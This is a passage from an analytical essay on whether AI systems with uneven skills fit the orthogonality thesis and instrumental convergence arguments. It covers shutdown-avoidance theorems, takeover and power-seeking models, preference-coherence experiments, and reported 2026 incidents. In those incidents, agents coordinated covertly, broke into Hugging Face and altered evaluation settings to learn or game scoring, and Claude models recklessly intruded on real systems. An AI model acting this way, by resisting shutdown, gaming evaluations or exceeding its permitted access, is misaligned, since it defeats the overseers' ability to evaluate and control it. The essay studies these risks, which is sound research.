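Häggström has the better argument about whether the premises can fit together, but he goes too far when he says it makes sense to view all intelligence as instrumental. A skill can serve a goal and also change it. A salesman who learns to understand his customers so that he can sell to them may come to care about them. This can't happen to the paperclip machine because Häggström assumes that its goal is a fixed standard that no other thought can alter. He admits that his defense of this assumption would be somewhat circular if the Moral Realism Tall Order were true. The assumption may also be wrong for machines whose goals are less separate from their skills.

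### A possible combination may not be a likely one

Müller and Cannon's reconstruction has another gap, whichever kind of intelligence it uses. Its second premise is that a capable AI *can* have harmful goals, but we also need some reason to think that a system people actually build might have them.

It is easy to slide from the possibility claim to the much stronger claim that intelligence and goals are unrelated, partly because people often use "orthogonal" to mean "unrelated". For a given way of building AI, being unrelated would mean that

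P(G | s) = P(G)

for every profile *s* and goal G, so knowing a system's skills would tell us nothing about its goals. The possibility claim says only that some agent could have both *s* and G, even if nobody ever builds one.

Suppose a company trains 1,000 systems, and 500 of them understand people well. Five of those 500 have harmful goals, compared with 100 of the other 500. Skills and goals are related here, but both kinds of system can have harmful goals. The five could be more dangerous than the 100, because they understand the people they might want to manipulate.

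Careful statements of the thesis make only the weaker claim. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) explains it as the claim that an AI's skill at means-ends reasoning doesn't guarantee that it will value human welfare or be averse to power. Bostrom notes in a footnote that it may not be easy to give a superintelligence whatever goal we choose. Armstrong expects developers to aim for a narrow range of goals, and says the thesis is mainly a warning to them not to rely on intelligence to produce good goals.

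The stronger claim is probably false for the systems that companies build, because the same developers and much of the same training shape both the systems' skills and their goals. Armstrong does point out that eminent scientists have ranged from the humanitarian Darwin to the vindictive Newton. This suggests that intelligence and ethics are only loosely connected in people, but a handful of biographies is weak evidence about machines.

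Treating intelligence as a profile of separate skills also lets researchers ask more precise questions about how it relates to goals. They could ask whether systems that understand people better are also more likely to respect their wishes, rather than whether more intelligent systems have better goals. The answer might be different for skill at hacking or chemistry.

A close relationship between skills and goals wouldn't guarantee that an AI's goals were good. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) dismisses the paperclip story as highly unrealistic because intelligence and values are not fully separate. What an evolved organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so its intelligence is "inherently value-laden". But a system that learned everything it knows while making paperclips would also have value-laden intelligence, with the wrong values.

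### How training ties goals to skills

Beren Millidge (2023), in *Orthogonality is expensive*, explains why goals and skills tend to become entangled in machine learning. The orthogonality thesis fits most naturally with an agent that has three separate parts: a world model that predicts the results of actions, a reward function that rates those results, and a planner that picks the best action. Such an agent chooses

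a* = the action *a* that maximizes Σ P(o | a) × R(o)

where P(o | a) is the probability that action *a* leads to outcome *o*, and R(o) is the reward for that outcome. Anyone who wants the agent to pursue something else can replace R and leave the rest alone.

Planning from scratch at every step takes a lot of computation, so developers often train an agent to go straight from a situation to an action. A warehouse robot rewarded for bringing parcels to the north door may learn to turn left at the shelves without storing any plan or map. If its owner starts rewarding deliveries to the south door instead, the robot will still turn left until it has had more training. It may also have no knowledge of where the south door is to reuse, because that didn't affect its earlier reward.

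In a system like this, the skill profile depends on the goal. The robot is good at delivering to the north door but bad at delivering to the south door, so nobody can give it a new goal and keep its skills the same. This undermines the idea that we should expect any goal to go with any skills by default, though it doesn't refute the possibility claim, since another robot could have learned the southern route. Millidge describes full separation as one end of a trade-off, where an agent is more flexible but has to learn and store much that its present goal doesn't require. Humans and powerful deep learning systems fall somewhere in between.

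Language models seem more flexible than the robot, at least for the tasks people give them. The same model can argue for either side of a dispute, depending on the prompt. This makes Armstrong's oracle argument more practical, because someone could direct a broadly skilled model toward almost any goal they can describe. But an instruction in a prompt is not a final goal, so a model can follow many different instructions and still have other tendencies that are hard to separate from its skills.

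Taylor connects entanglement to a stronger version of the thesis from Eliezer Yudkowsky, which says that making an intelligent agent pursue a goal adds no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. Taylor takes this to mean roughly that

code length of agent ≈ code length of intelligence + code length of goal + a constant

If a goal can reuse concepts that the agent's skills already need, the program for both will be shorter, so some combinations of skills and goals are more natural than others. If each extra bit halved an agent's likelihood, as it halves the weights in Legg and Hutter's formula, a goal that saved ten bits would be about a thousand times more likely to go with those skills. Nobody knows whether real training favors short programs anywhere near this strongly, but the example shows how a combination could be possible and still very rare.

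The essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible, but argues that competition would work against it. It would have to keep its concept of a paperclip intact as its understanding of the world changed, while its rivals pursued greater intelligence directly. The essay therefore expects goals to drift toward "intelligence optimization itself", which might still be very bad for humans. It also concedes that a machine with a narrow goal might defeat its rivals before this pressure had much effect. One commenter notes that ants are enormously successful without being sophisticated, because they fit their environments well.

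The bundle view raises a further problem for this prediction, because an agent that wants more intelligence for its own sake has to decide which skills to improve when it can't improve them all. A paperclip maximizer can choose the ones that lead to more paperclips, but an agent that values only intelligence needs some way of weighing theorem-proving against persuasion, and different environments will reward different choices. This argument against orthogonality therefore relies more on a single scale than Bostrom's thesis does.

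## Would a system with uneven skills still seek power and resources?

A paperclip maximizer would treat money, electricity and its own survival the same way it treats its skills, as means to make more paperclips. If instrumental convergence is true, agents with very different final goals would seek the same things, so we can partly predict how an AI will act without knowing its goals.

*The Basic AI Drives* (2008), by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, made an early version of the argument. It warned that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off and try to break into other machines, unless its designers took special care. Bostrom developed the argument in 2012. An AI whose only final goal is to calculate digits of pi has a reason to survive and to keep that goal, because it will stop calculating if someone destroys it or gives it a new one. It also has a reason to seek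 faster hardware, better technology and more electricity, since these would all help it calculate more digits. An AI that wanted to cure cancer could reason in much the same way.

So far the argument shows only that certain things would be useful. Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them, but Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that this doesn't follow. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve many goals, but Gallow is unlikely to pursue it, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that the case for catastrophe needs the even stronger claim that many agents would pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank for it, and very few want to rule the world.

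An agent's skills affect all of these claims because they help determine what is useful to it, how hard that is to get, and how much of it the agent could obtain.

### What the argument requires

If we go through the pi example step by step, the "sufficient level of intelligence" turns into four more specific requirements:

- The agent needs a goal about the world. A chess engine aims for checkmate on a board inside the program, and nothing that happens to its computer counts for or against that goal.
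- It needs a model of its own situation. To see a reason to survive, it has to represent the fact that it runs on machines that people can switch off.
- It has to plan across domains. Money helps with pi only if the agent can work out that money buys computers and that computers produce digits.
- It needs the means to act. These may be skills, such as hacking or persuasion, or things that people have given it, such as a bank account or an internet connection.

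The first requirement is a kind of goal, the second and third are particular skills, and the fourth depends partly on other people's decisions. None of them is a general level of ability. A program could prove theorems better than any mathematician without knowing that it runs on a computer. Müller and Cannon's Go program likewise can't think outside its frame. A system with mediocre scores on most tests might still meet all four requirements.

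The single threshold therefore becomes a set of minimum skill levels. Once a system meets them, its skills affect which means are worth having. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. On the simplest account, something promotes a goal if it makes success more likely. A laboratory then promotes a system's goals only if the system can run experiments. Money is useful to more systems because it can buy other people's skills, but the system still has to know what to buy and whom to trust.

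Joseph Carlsmith's definition of risky systems, from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), is close to this list and doesn't mention intelligence. It has three parts:

- Advanced capability means that the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering or persuasion.
- Planning means that it makes and carries out plans to reach its objectives, based on a model of the world.
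- Strategic awareness means that this model represents, with reasonable accuracy, what the system would gain from having power over people and its surroundings.

Carlsmith's argument requires the system to be superhuman only at *some* set of powerful tasks, so its skills can be very uneven. Elsewhere he writes of "suitably strategic and intelligent agents", but the argument seems to work equally well without the words "and intelligent".

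### One overwhelming skill

If a few superhuman skills are enough, the most dangerous system may not be the most general one. Armstrong explored this possibility in 2014 in a forum post called *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*. The post imagines systems with three kinds of intelligence (social, spatial and scientific), each on a scale from 0 to 100. A system's power is the product of the three, so a system that completely lacks one of them has no power at all. Suppose that the following three systems are equally hard to build:

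| Social | Spatial | Scientific | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 20 | 5 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 5 | 5 | 2,500 |

The most specialized system is the most powerful, even though the formula penalizes weaknesses. Armstrong concludes that the most dangerous AI might combine "a bare minimum amount of general intelligence" with an overwhelming advantage in one narrow area. One commenter compares the system in the last row to a dictator who is brilliant at taking power but stupid about how to use it.

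The numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends heavily on assuming that the three systems are equally hard to build. By the same formula, such a profile might not last. Raising either of the 5s to 10 would double the system's power, while its social skill is already at the maximum, so developers would gain most by fixing the weaknesses, unless those were very hard to fix. Armstrong thinks they might be, for instance if better spatial skills upset a balance that the social skills depend on.

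Other commenters doubt that a specialized system would gain much power. A paperclip maker that was poor at mining and research might leave people enough time to stop it. A narrow system also depends on a single way to take over, whereas a general one can search through many. These are good reasons to think that people could defeat a specialized system more easily, but not that it wouldn't try. Even a failed attempt by a superhuman hacker could do a lot of damage.

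### Counting the reasons to stay on

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of the informal argument into theorems. In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. An optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. They take any set of rewards, shuffle which state gets which, and ask what the optimal policy does in most of the shuffled versions.

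For example, an agent can let people shut it down, which leads to one permanent state, or it can stay on and choose among three others: running a laboratory, a company or a newspaper. It can remain in any of these three forever, and it cares only about its long-run average reward.

If we draw the four rewards at random from the same distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest one. Staying on is therefore best three times in four. Shuffling a fixed set of rewards gives the same answer, since 18 of the 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four states put the 4 in a state that the agent can reach only by staying on. With *n* such states, the probability that staying on is best is *n*/(*n* + 1).

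The agent in this example avoids shutdown because staying on gives it more chances to reach an outcome with higher reward, not because it fears being shut down. Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the video game Pac-Man. A player who dies right away can only end up at the "game over" screen, while one who survives can reach thousands of other lasting states. Most reward functions therefore favor staying alive, including many that look nothing like the game's real score.

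The small case assumes that the agent can run a laboratory, a company and a newspaper. Suppose instead that it can run only the laboratory. Then it can reach one lasting state by staying on and one by shutting down, so staying on is best only half the time and no longer has an advantage. This is true even though an agent with other skills could still run the company or the newspaper. Likewise, the general theorem about shutdown guarantees a strict tendency to avoid shutdown only if the agent can reach at least three lasting states, including shutdown itself.

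Most skills are a matter of degree. Suppose the agent is certain to succeed with the laboratory. It can also try either the company or the newspaper, with a probability *q* of success, and it falls back on the laboratory if it fails. If the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then

P(staying on is best) = 1/2 + *q*/4

The laboratory alone is worth 1/2 on average, and the best of the three is worth 3/4. Having all three available therefore adds 1/4 on average, but the agent gets only a fraction *q* of that gain, so staying on is worth 1/2 + *q*/4. This is also the probability that the agent chooses to stay on, because the reward for shutdown is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An agent that succeeds one time in five would choose to stay on 55% of the time. The choice depends on the agent's own estimate of *q*, so an agent that overrates its skills may resist shutdown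 for the sake of things it can't do.

The definition of power that Turner and colleagues use also depends on what the agent can reach:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

V(s, γ) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, if it multiplies a reward *t* steps away by γᵗ. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent is already there. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step, and the formula then averages over possible reward functions. In the small case, two agents in the same position have different amounts of power because their skills differ. Staying on gives a power of 3/4 to the agent with all three skills, but only 1/2, the same as shutdown, to the one that can only run a laboratory.

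Real systems rarely act optimally. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the earlier results in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), showing that similar tendencies arise in many decision-making procedures that someone can aim at different outcomes by changing a setting. This makes the theorems more relevant to uneven systems, which make plenty of mistakes. But nobody can usefully aim a system at an outcome it lacks the skills to reach, so the problem of missing skills presumably remains.

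### What random goals can tell us

Thorstad objects that these results depend on how we divide the world into states. Suppose the designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a group of harmless states that the agent can never leave, each with a different way of counting sheep. With nine such states, staying out of Dreamland is best only three times in twelve. Agents might really enter Dreamland, which would make the danger easy to avoid. But if a sophisticated agent would treat nine ways of counting sheep as hardly different from one, the number of states is a poor guide to what it will do.

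One reply is that the calculation works only if the rewards are independent. Nine nearly identical states should have nearly identical rewards, so together they count as roughly one, but a laboratory, a company and a newspaper differ in ways that would matter for many goals. This reply defends the small case, but it means accepting part of Thorstad's objection, because we have to know something about the agent's goals to decide which differences matter. The theorems were attractive because they seemed to require so little of that knowledge.

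Thorstad also argues that shuffling rewards reveals little about how a trained agent will behave. Someone might value helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make this person a robber, but their upbringing made the swapped values unlikely, and training might do the same for an AI. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. As with the orthogonality thesis, the theorems describe possible goals, and we need evidence about training to know which ones are likely.

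Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The model refused to infect everyone with tumors to speed up its research. This suggests that a language model can fill in much of what a badly worded goal leaves out. But a good answer to a question is weak evidence about what a system will do hours into a difficult task, because judging an action and carrying out a plan may require different skills.

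Gallow grants for the sake of argument that goals are random, and still finds much less convergence than Bostrom did. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires assign a number to every way the world could turn out. We know nothing about these numbers, so we treat them as random and independent. In a single choice between two actions, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other, even if one is to seize resources. Gallow does find three biases in other kinds of decisions.

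Sia tends to make choices that leave her more choices later. Suppose she sees five prizes, one per day, and the game ends when she takes one. She takes the first prize only if she prefers it to all the others, which happens one time in five, so she waits 80% of the time. The arithmetic is the same as in the shutdown case. But Gallow points out that wanting more choices is different from wanting to survive. If a safe option ends the game and Russian roulette leads to further choices if she survives, Sia will often prefer the roulette. Getting rid of humans might also leave her with fewer decisions to make, since other agents tend to create decisions for her.

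She also tends to keep her present desires, because a future self with different desires may choose things she doesn't want now. Gallow considers this the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

Finally, Sia favors actions with more predictable results. An action with many possible results mixes ones she likes with ones she dislikes, so it is less likely to be the one she prefers. In one of Gallow's examples, she chooses the most predictable of three actions about 38% of the time and the least predictable about 29%. Gallow sees no link between this bias and the pursuit of resources. There may be one for a system with uneven skills, because an agent can usually predict the results of its actions better where it is skilled. A system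 that is very good at hacking but bad at dealing with people would be surer of the result of a hack than of a negotiation, so it would lean slightly toward hacking even if its goals were random.

### Power is only partly ordered

Christian Tarsney partly defends convergence in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. If one position offers every lottery that another does and some more, an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose the first. If that position extends the range in every direction, any agent that prefers some outcomes to others is almost certain to choose it, and would even accept some risk to reach it.

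Several means on Bostrom's list fit this description reasonably well. An agent that survives can still do nothing, so it keeps every lottery it would have had if it died. Free information is similar, because the agent can ignore it. Money and computing power come close to extending the range of lotteries in every direction, though Tarsney admits that this takes a lot of idealization.

None of this requires a single scale of intelligence. If one system is at least as good as another at every skill, it can normally bring about everything the other can from the same position, so it has at least as much power. If each is better than the other at some skills, there may be no answer to which has more power.

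Tarsney proves that a similar problem affects positions. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, an agent can rule out any one of them, and the other three are then equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, and the other three each have a probability of 1/6. Consider two agents, one that is happy with everything except a single outcome and another that wants only a single outcome:

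| Agent | Chance of a good result if it can rule one out | Chance if it can raise one |
|---|---|---|
| Happy with three of the four outcomes | 1 | 5/6 |
| Happy with one of the four outcomes | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first agent will choose to rule out the bad outcome, and the second to raise the good one. We can't say which position agents generally prefer without knowing something about their goals, so no complete ranking of positions by power will predict what they do.

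Tarsney argues that convergence is more predictive if agents have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, since that would let them achieve almost any goal. It is relatively unpredictive in a world like ours, where even the strongest actors face rivals and seeking power has drawbacks. A system with uneven skills seems closer to the second case, because a serious weakness would limit what it could achieve unless it could get the missing skill from people or other systems. So the most predictive form of convergence depends on a system having broad competence or getting it through others.

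More power for one agent doesn't always mean less for another. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza are so deferential that they would go along with any suggestion, so each of them has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict becomes likely when agents want different things and won't give way. Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals, but notes that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

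### One capability variable or several

Two models from late 2026 relate capability to power in very different ways. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) imagines humans and an AI bargaining over how to divide one unit of resources. The AI's capability, κ, is how much it achieves toward its own goal per unit of resources. Its independence, θ, is the fraction of that productivity it would keep without human labor and institutions.

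If the AI doesn't care about humans and keeps everything, it achieves κθ. If it gives humans a share *x* that is large enough to keep them working, it achieves κ(1 − *x*). The deal is therefore worthwhile for the AI only if

κ(1 − *x*) > κθ, or 1 − *x* > θ

Suppose humans need 20% of the resources to be as well off as they were before AI. A deal can then leave them better off as long as θ is below 0.8. This condition doesn't depend on the AI's capability, so making the AI a thousand times more productive would not change it.

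Mohseni still expects the relationship to turn against humans as capability grows, because the model assumes that other things change with it. The AI becomes more independent, gains bargaining power and can do more harm to humans if talks fail, while any loss that humans can impose shrinks relative to what the AI produces. Mohseni also assumes that the AI's goals are "insatiable", meaning that as capability rises, the value of extra resources to the AI grows without limit relative to their value to humans. Instrumental convergence supports part of this premise, since almost any open-ended goal benefits from more resources. Once humans have lost their leverage, only an almost perfectly aligned AI would leave them as well off as before.

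With uneven skills, these quantities could move separately. An AI might become extraordinarily productive at research and still need people to build its chip factories and repair its power lines. Its κ would rise sharply while its θ hardly changed. Mohseni acknowledges that the links to capability are assumptions, and the bargaining results hold without them. But we could no longer expect human leverage to decline along one path as capability rises.

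Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, keep such factors apart from the start. They describe an autonomous system's potential for consequential action as

Π = g(C, A, X, P, S)

where C is capability, A is autonomy, X is access to the outside world, P is persistence over time, and S is strategic competence, which includes anticipating how others will respond. They stress that a narrow capability can have large effects through a powerful interface, and that the same model carries different risks in an isolated test and in a company's network. Resources or continued operation might become useful means for a system, depending on the system and the limits people place on it.

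Sienicki and Sienicki's formula fits uneven systems much better, but they don't specify the function g or any scale for its inputs. We therefore can't use it to determine whether more autonomy would be worse than more access, or whether strong safeguards on one could make up for weak safeguards on the other. Mohseni's model gives definite answers, but its prediction of steady decline comes from assuming that separate things rise together. For an uneven system, it would be more useful to keep Mohseni's equations and estimate independence, bargaining power and the costs of conflict separately.

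### What uneven systems have done

By 2026, AI agents had enough of these skills to cause real incidents. An agent in such an incident may have been seeking convergent means, which are things that would help with a very wide range of goals. Or it may only have been reckless, doing whatever its present task seemed to require and ignoring the harm. A break-in could be either, so we have to look at why the agent did it, whether it took more than the task needed, and whether it tried to keep what it gained.

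In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation, published in August 2026 as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

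This is a limited kind of convergent behavior. Knowing how a test is scored helps an agent do well whatever the test asks, so agents with many different tasks would have a reason to find out. Tarsney's argument also covers information as a means. But an agent that wanted to count sand would have no use for the scoring rules, and the motive METR describes doesn't suggest a wish to survive or accumulate resources.

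Another incident that month comes closer to the usual idea of power-seeking. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), OpenAI said that five agents ran commands on its research computers on July 19, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. Agents that can change how people evaluate them have some control over their own situation, which could help them pursue many goals. But everything they reportedly changed or took related to evaluation, which fits an excessive focus on the score at least as well as a general interest in power.

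Anthropic's incidents look more like recklessness. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic judged the models' behavior misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

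Breaking into systems was part of the exercise, so the break-ins alone don't show that the models were seeking access for other purposes. The models also didn't hide their actions, which is weak evidence against a plan to keep that access. It is weak because a model that believes it is in a simulation has little reason to hide, and because Anthropic was assessing its own products.

These models were skilled enough to get into real systems but failed to recognize where they were, and in Anthropic's cases this failure contributed to the harm. The convergence argument applies only to agents that understand their own situation. Lacking this skill can make deliberate power-seeking less likely but accidents more likely, so a system can be dangerous without meeting all the requirements for convergence.

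Experiments could distinguish convergence from recklessness better than incidents do. Researchers could give agents unrelated tasks, such as proving a theorem and planning a menu, in the same closed environment. If the agents sought extra computer access whatever the task, that would be evidence of convergence, because recklessness alone would lead them to seek different things for different tasks. The researchers could then take away one skill or tool at a time. If agents that could no longer write code began to seek help from people instead of access to computers, that would show that the means they converge on depend on their skills.

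## Does a mind made of many skills have one set of goals?

The orthogonality thesis and the convergence argument both assume that an agent has a single level of intelligence and a single final goal. Replacing the level of intelligence with a skill profile addresses only the first assumption. The second concerns coherence, the degree to which a system's choices across situations fit one stable set of goals.

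A system can have many abilities without having one consistent set of goals. A national government can build bridges, run hospitals and fight wars, while one ministry subsidizes coal and another pays people to stop burning it. A chess engine, by contrast, has one narrow skill, and every move serves a single aim. If a very capable AI resembled the government, we couldn't predict its behavior by asking what would best serve a single goal, because different parts of its behavior would serve different goals.

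### Why competence might bring coherence

One argument, which philosophers call the money pump, is that others can exploit an incoherent agent. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent to swap a fruit for one it prefers. It starts with an apple. A trader gives it a cherry for the apple, a banana for the cherry, and then the original apple for the banana, charging a cent each time. The agent ends up with the same apple and three cents less, and the trader can repeat this forever.

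In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a related theorem. If an agent can compare any two options (completeness), has no cycles in its preferences (transitivity), and meets two further conditions on how it treats risk, then it chooses as if it were maximizing expected utility. Expected utility is the same sum that the planner in Millidge's three-part agent maximizes, but with a single utility U for each outcome in place of the reward. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others have inferred that as agents become more capable, they will stop losing in such ways and look increasingly like maximizers of a single U.

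Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a different argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say that solving long, hard problems requires something like wanting, by which they mean a pattern of behavior, not a feeling. A chess engine feels nothing, but it defends its queen and keeps finding ways to win, whatever its opponent does. Long tasks contain obstacles nobody foresaw, so training a system to finish them rewards whatever gets it past those obstacles.

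As Carlsmith summarizes the book, they expect training to leave an AI with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn reward, rather than one tidy goal, and a powerful system acting on them would cause a catastrophe. The argument therefore depends more on persistence than on the AI having a single goal.

A model can be persistent within each task without having the same goal across tasks. It may work hard to fix a program on Monday and to improve a poem on Tuesday, with no further aim that both tasks serve. Persistence within a single task is enough to cause trouble, as when about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how one evaluation was scored. But a plan to gain power over several years would need an aim that lasts beyond the task.

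### What the theorems leave open

The AI researcher Rohin Shah pointed out in 2018 that any behavior maximizes some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches perfectly maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to every history of the world in which it twitches on schedule and 0 to all others. The money pump works only because we assumed that the agent cares about fruit and money. If it enjoys trading, it has spent three cents on three trades it enjoyed. To predict that capable agents will pursue simple goals about the world, we need an assumption about what they value that isn't part of the theorem.

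The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that the theorems also fail to show that agents must have complete preferences to avoid exploitation. Suppose someone can't rank a job in Paris against a very different job in Lisbon, and still couldn't if the Paris job paid slightly less. They might swap Paris for Lisbon, then Lisbon for the worse-paid Paris job, and end up with something they like less than what they had. They can prevent this, while keeping their preferences incomplete, by never taking an option they like less than one they have already turned down.

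Incomplete preferences are what we might expect from a mind with several parts. John Wentworth, another AI researcher, noted in 2019 that a committee can have them if every member has a veto. Imagine two parts of one mind that value the jobs like this:

| | Paris | Paris, lower salary | Lisbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Part 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Part 1 blocks any move from Paris to Lisbon, and Part 2 blocks any move from Lisbon to Paris. Both accept a raise in Paris. The mind never swaps a job for a worse one, although it has no single ranking of the three jobs. Wentworth and David Lorell later argued that such parts would gain by making deals in advance, which would push the whole mind toward a single ranking. How far it moves depends on whether the parts can make and keep those deals.

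### Values as many influences

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, describes a person's values as many learned influences called shards. A shard is a set of computations that influences decisions in certain contexts because it led to reward in similar contexts before. For example, a child who grabs a carton and tastes juice becomes more likely to grab cartons, without forming a plan to maximize sweetness. Because different situations activate different shards, someone may run to help a stranger who falls in the street and never think about strangers in the next town.

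Even a system with one narrow skill can have more than one aim. In 2023, Turner and several colleagues studied a small network whose developers had trained it to find cheese in mazes, always placing the cheese near the top right corner. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending on features of the maze such as how close the cheese was. They also found 11 channels inside the network that tracked the cheese, and could partly steer the network by editing them.

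The maze network couldn't reflect on its aims. A more capable system might notice a conflict between two of its shards and resolve it. This is compatible with shard theory, according to which training doesn't produce a single goal by default.

If it is right, safety depends on which influences are active when an AI has a chance to do serious harm. Carlsmith similarly argues that developers can aim for motives that apply to actions, such as an aversion to resisting shutdown, and don't have to give an AI perfect long-term goals. These motives could be strange and still work, just as an image classifier can make inhuman mistakes and still be reliable enough to use. But Carlsmith concedes that an AI with some long-term aims might look for the nearest harmful plan that its aversions don't cover. Carlsmith considers it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives in AIs that are smarter than we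 are.

### Do models' choices fit one ranking?

The best-known evidence that coherence grows with capability comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred. They repeated the questions with the options in both orders and fitted a utility to each outcome:

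P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance, and Φ turns the result into a probability. If the averages are 1 apart and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the outcome with the higher average 84% of the time.

This formula predicted the choices of larger models more accurately, and their preferences had fewer cycles. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models did so in less than 1%. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Larger models were also more opposed to having their preferences changed.

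A coherent ranking can still be objectionable. GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) gave models a harder test. They built 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of one outcome, from least to most desirable, and had models compare every version with 30 unrelated outcomes. If a model prefers the fourth version to some unrelated outcome, it should also prefer the fifth. When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time. But when they compared a ladder's versions with an unrelated outcome, their preferences were consistent with the ladder's order across all seven versions only 59.5% of the time on average.

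Bigger models did not do consistently better. These are the results for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4:

| | Nano | Mini | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 25.3% | 54.1% | 41.3% |
| With reasoning | 58.2% | 74.3% | 58.6% |

The measure can be too strict or too lenient. One small dip fails a sequence, although most sequences rose fairly smoothly. A model that rejects all seven versions every time passes, because its preference never falls. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1%, and its curves were notably flat. The test shows that a good fit to a fixed list of outcomes can hide inconsistencies, but its scores are a poor way to rank models.

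Both teams only asked models what they preferred. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) instead made 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they chose. When the tasks were questions to answer, more capable models had fewer cycles (a correlation of −0.67), as Mazeika and colleagues had found. The evidence from occupational tasks was weaker. After the researchers excluded models that strongly favored an option because of its position, the correlation was only −0.25, which could easily be chance.

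The models avoided tedious work, such as alphabetizing, and almost always preferred abstract, reflective questions to practical ones from real people. Wang and colleagues note that developers had no obvious reason to train these preferences.

A consistent preference may also have little effect on other behavior. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven models and correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If the model won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who didn't know which was which preferred the work for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is about chance. Urging the models to try hard produced the better text 76.8% of the time,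 so they could have done better work for the outcomes they ranked high.

Experiments with games support the same conclusion. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, offered models points that came with penalties. When the penalty was a restriction of the model's capabilities, they rated the trade-offs that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made as weak and unstable. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the preferences models state when questioned with their choices in the final round of games, and finds that the two differ most consistently over the model's own payoff. We usually expect people's wants to affect both what they choose and how hard they work for it, but in language models these effects seem to be partly separate.

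### The hot mess hypothesis

The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed that more intelligent agents are less coherent. As a first test, Sohl-Dickstein had fourteen scientists draw up and rank a list of 60 animals, people, organizations and AI models. Five ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence. Within each category, the second group tended to give lower coherence rankings to the entities that the first group ranked as more intelligent.

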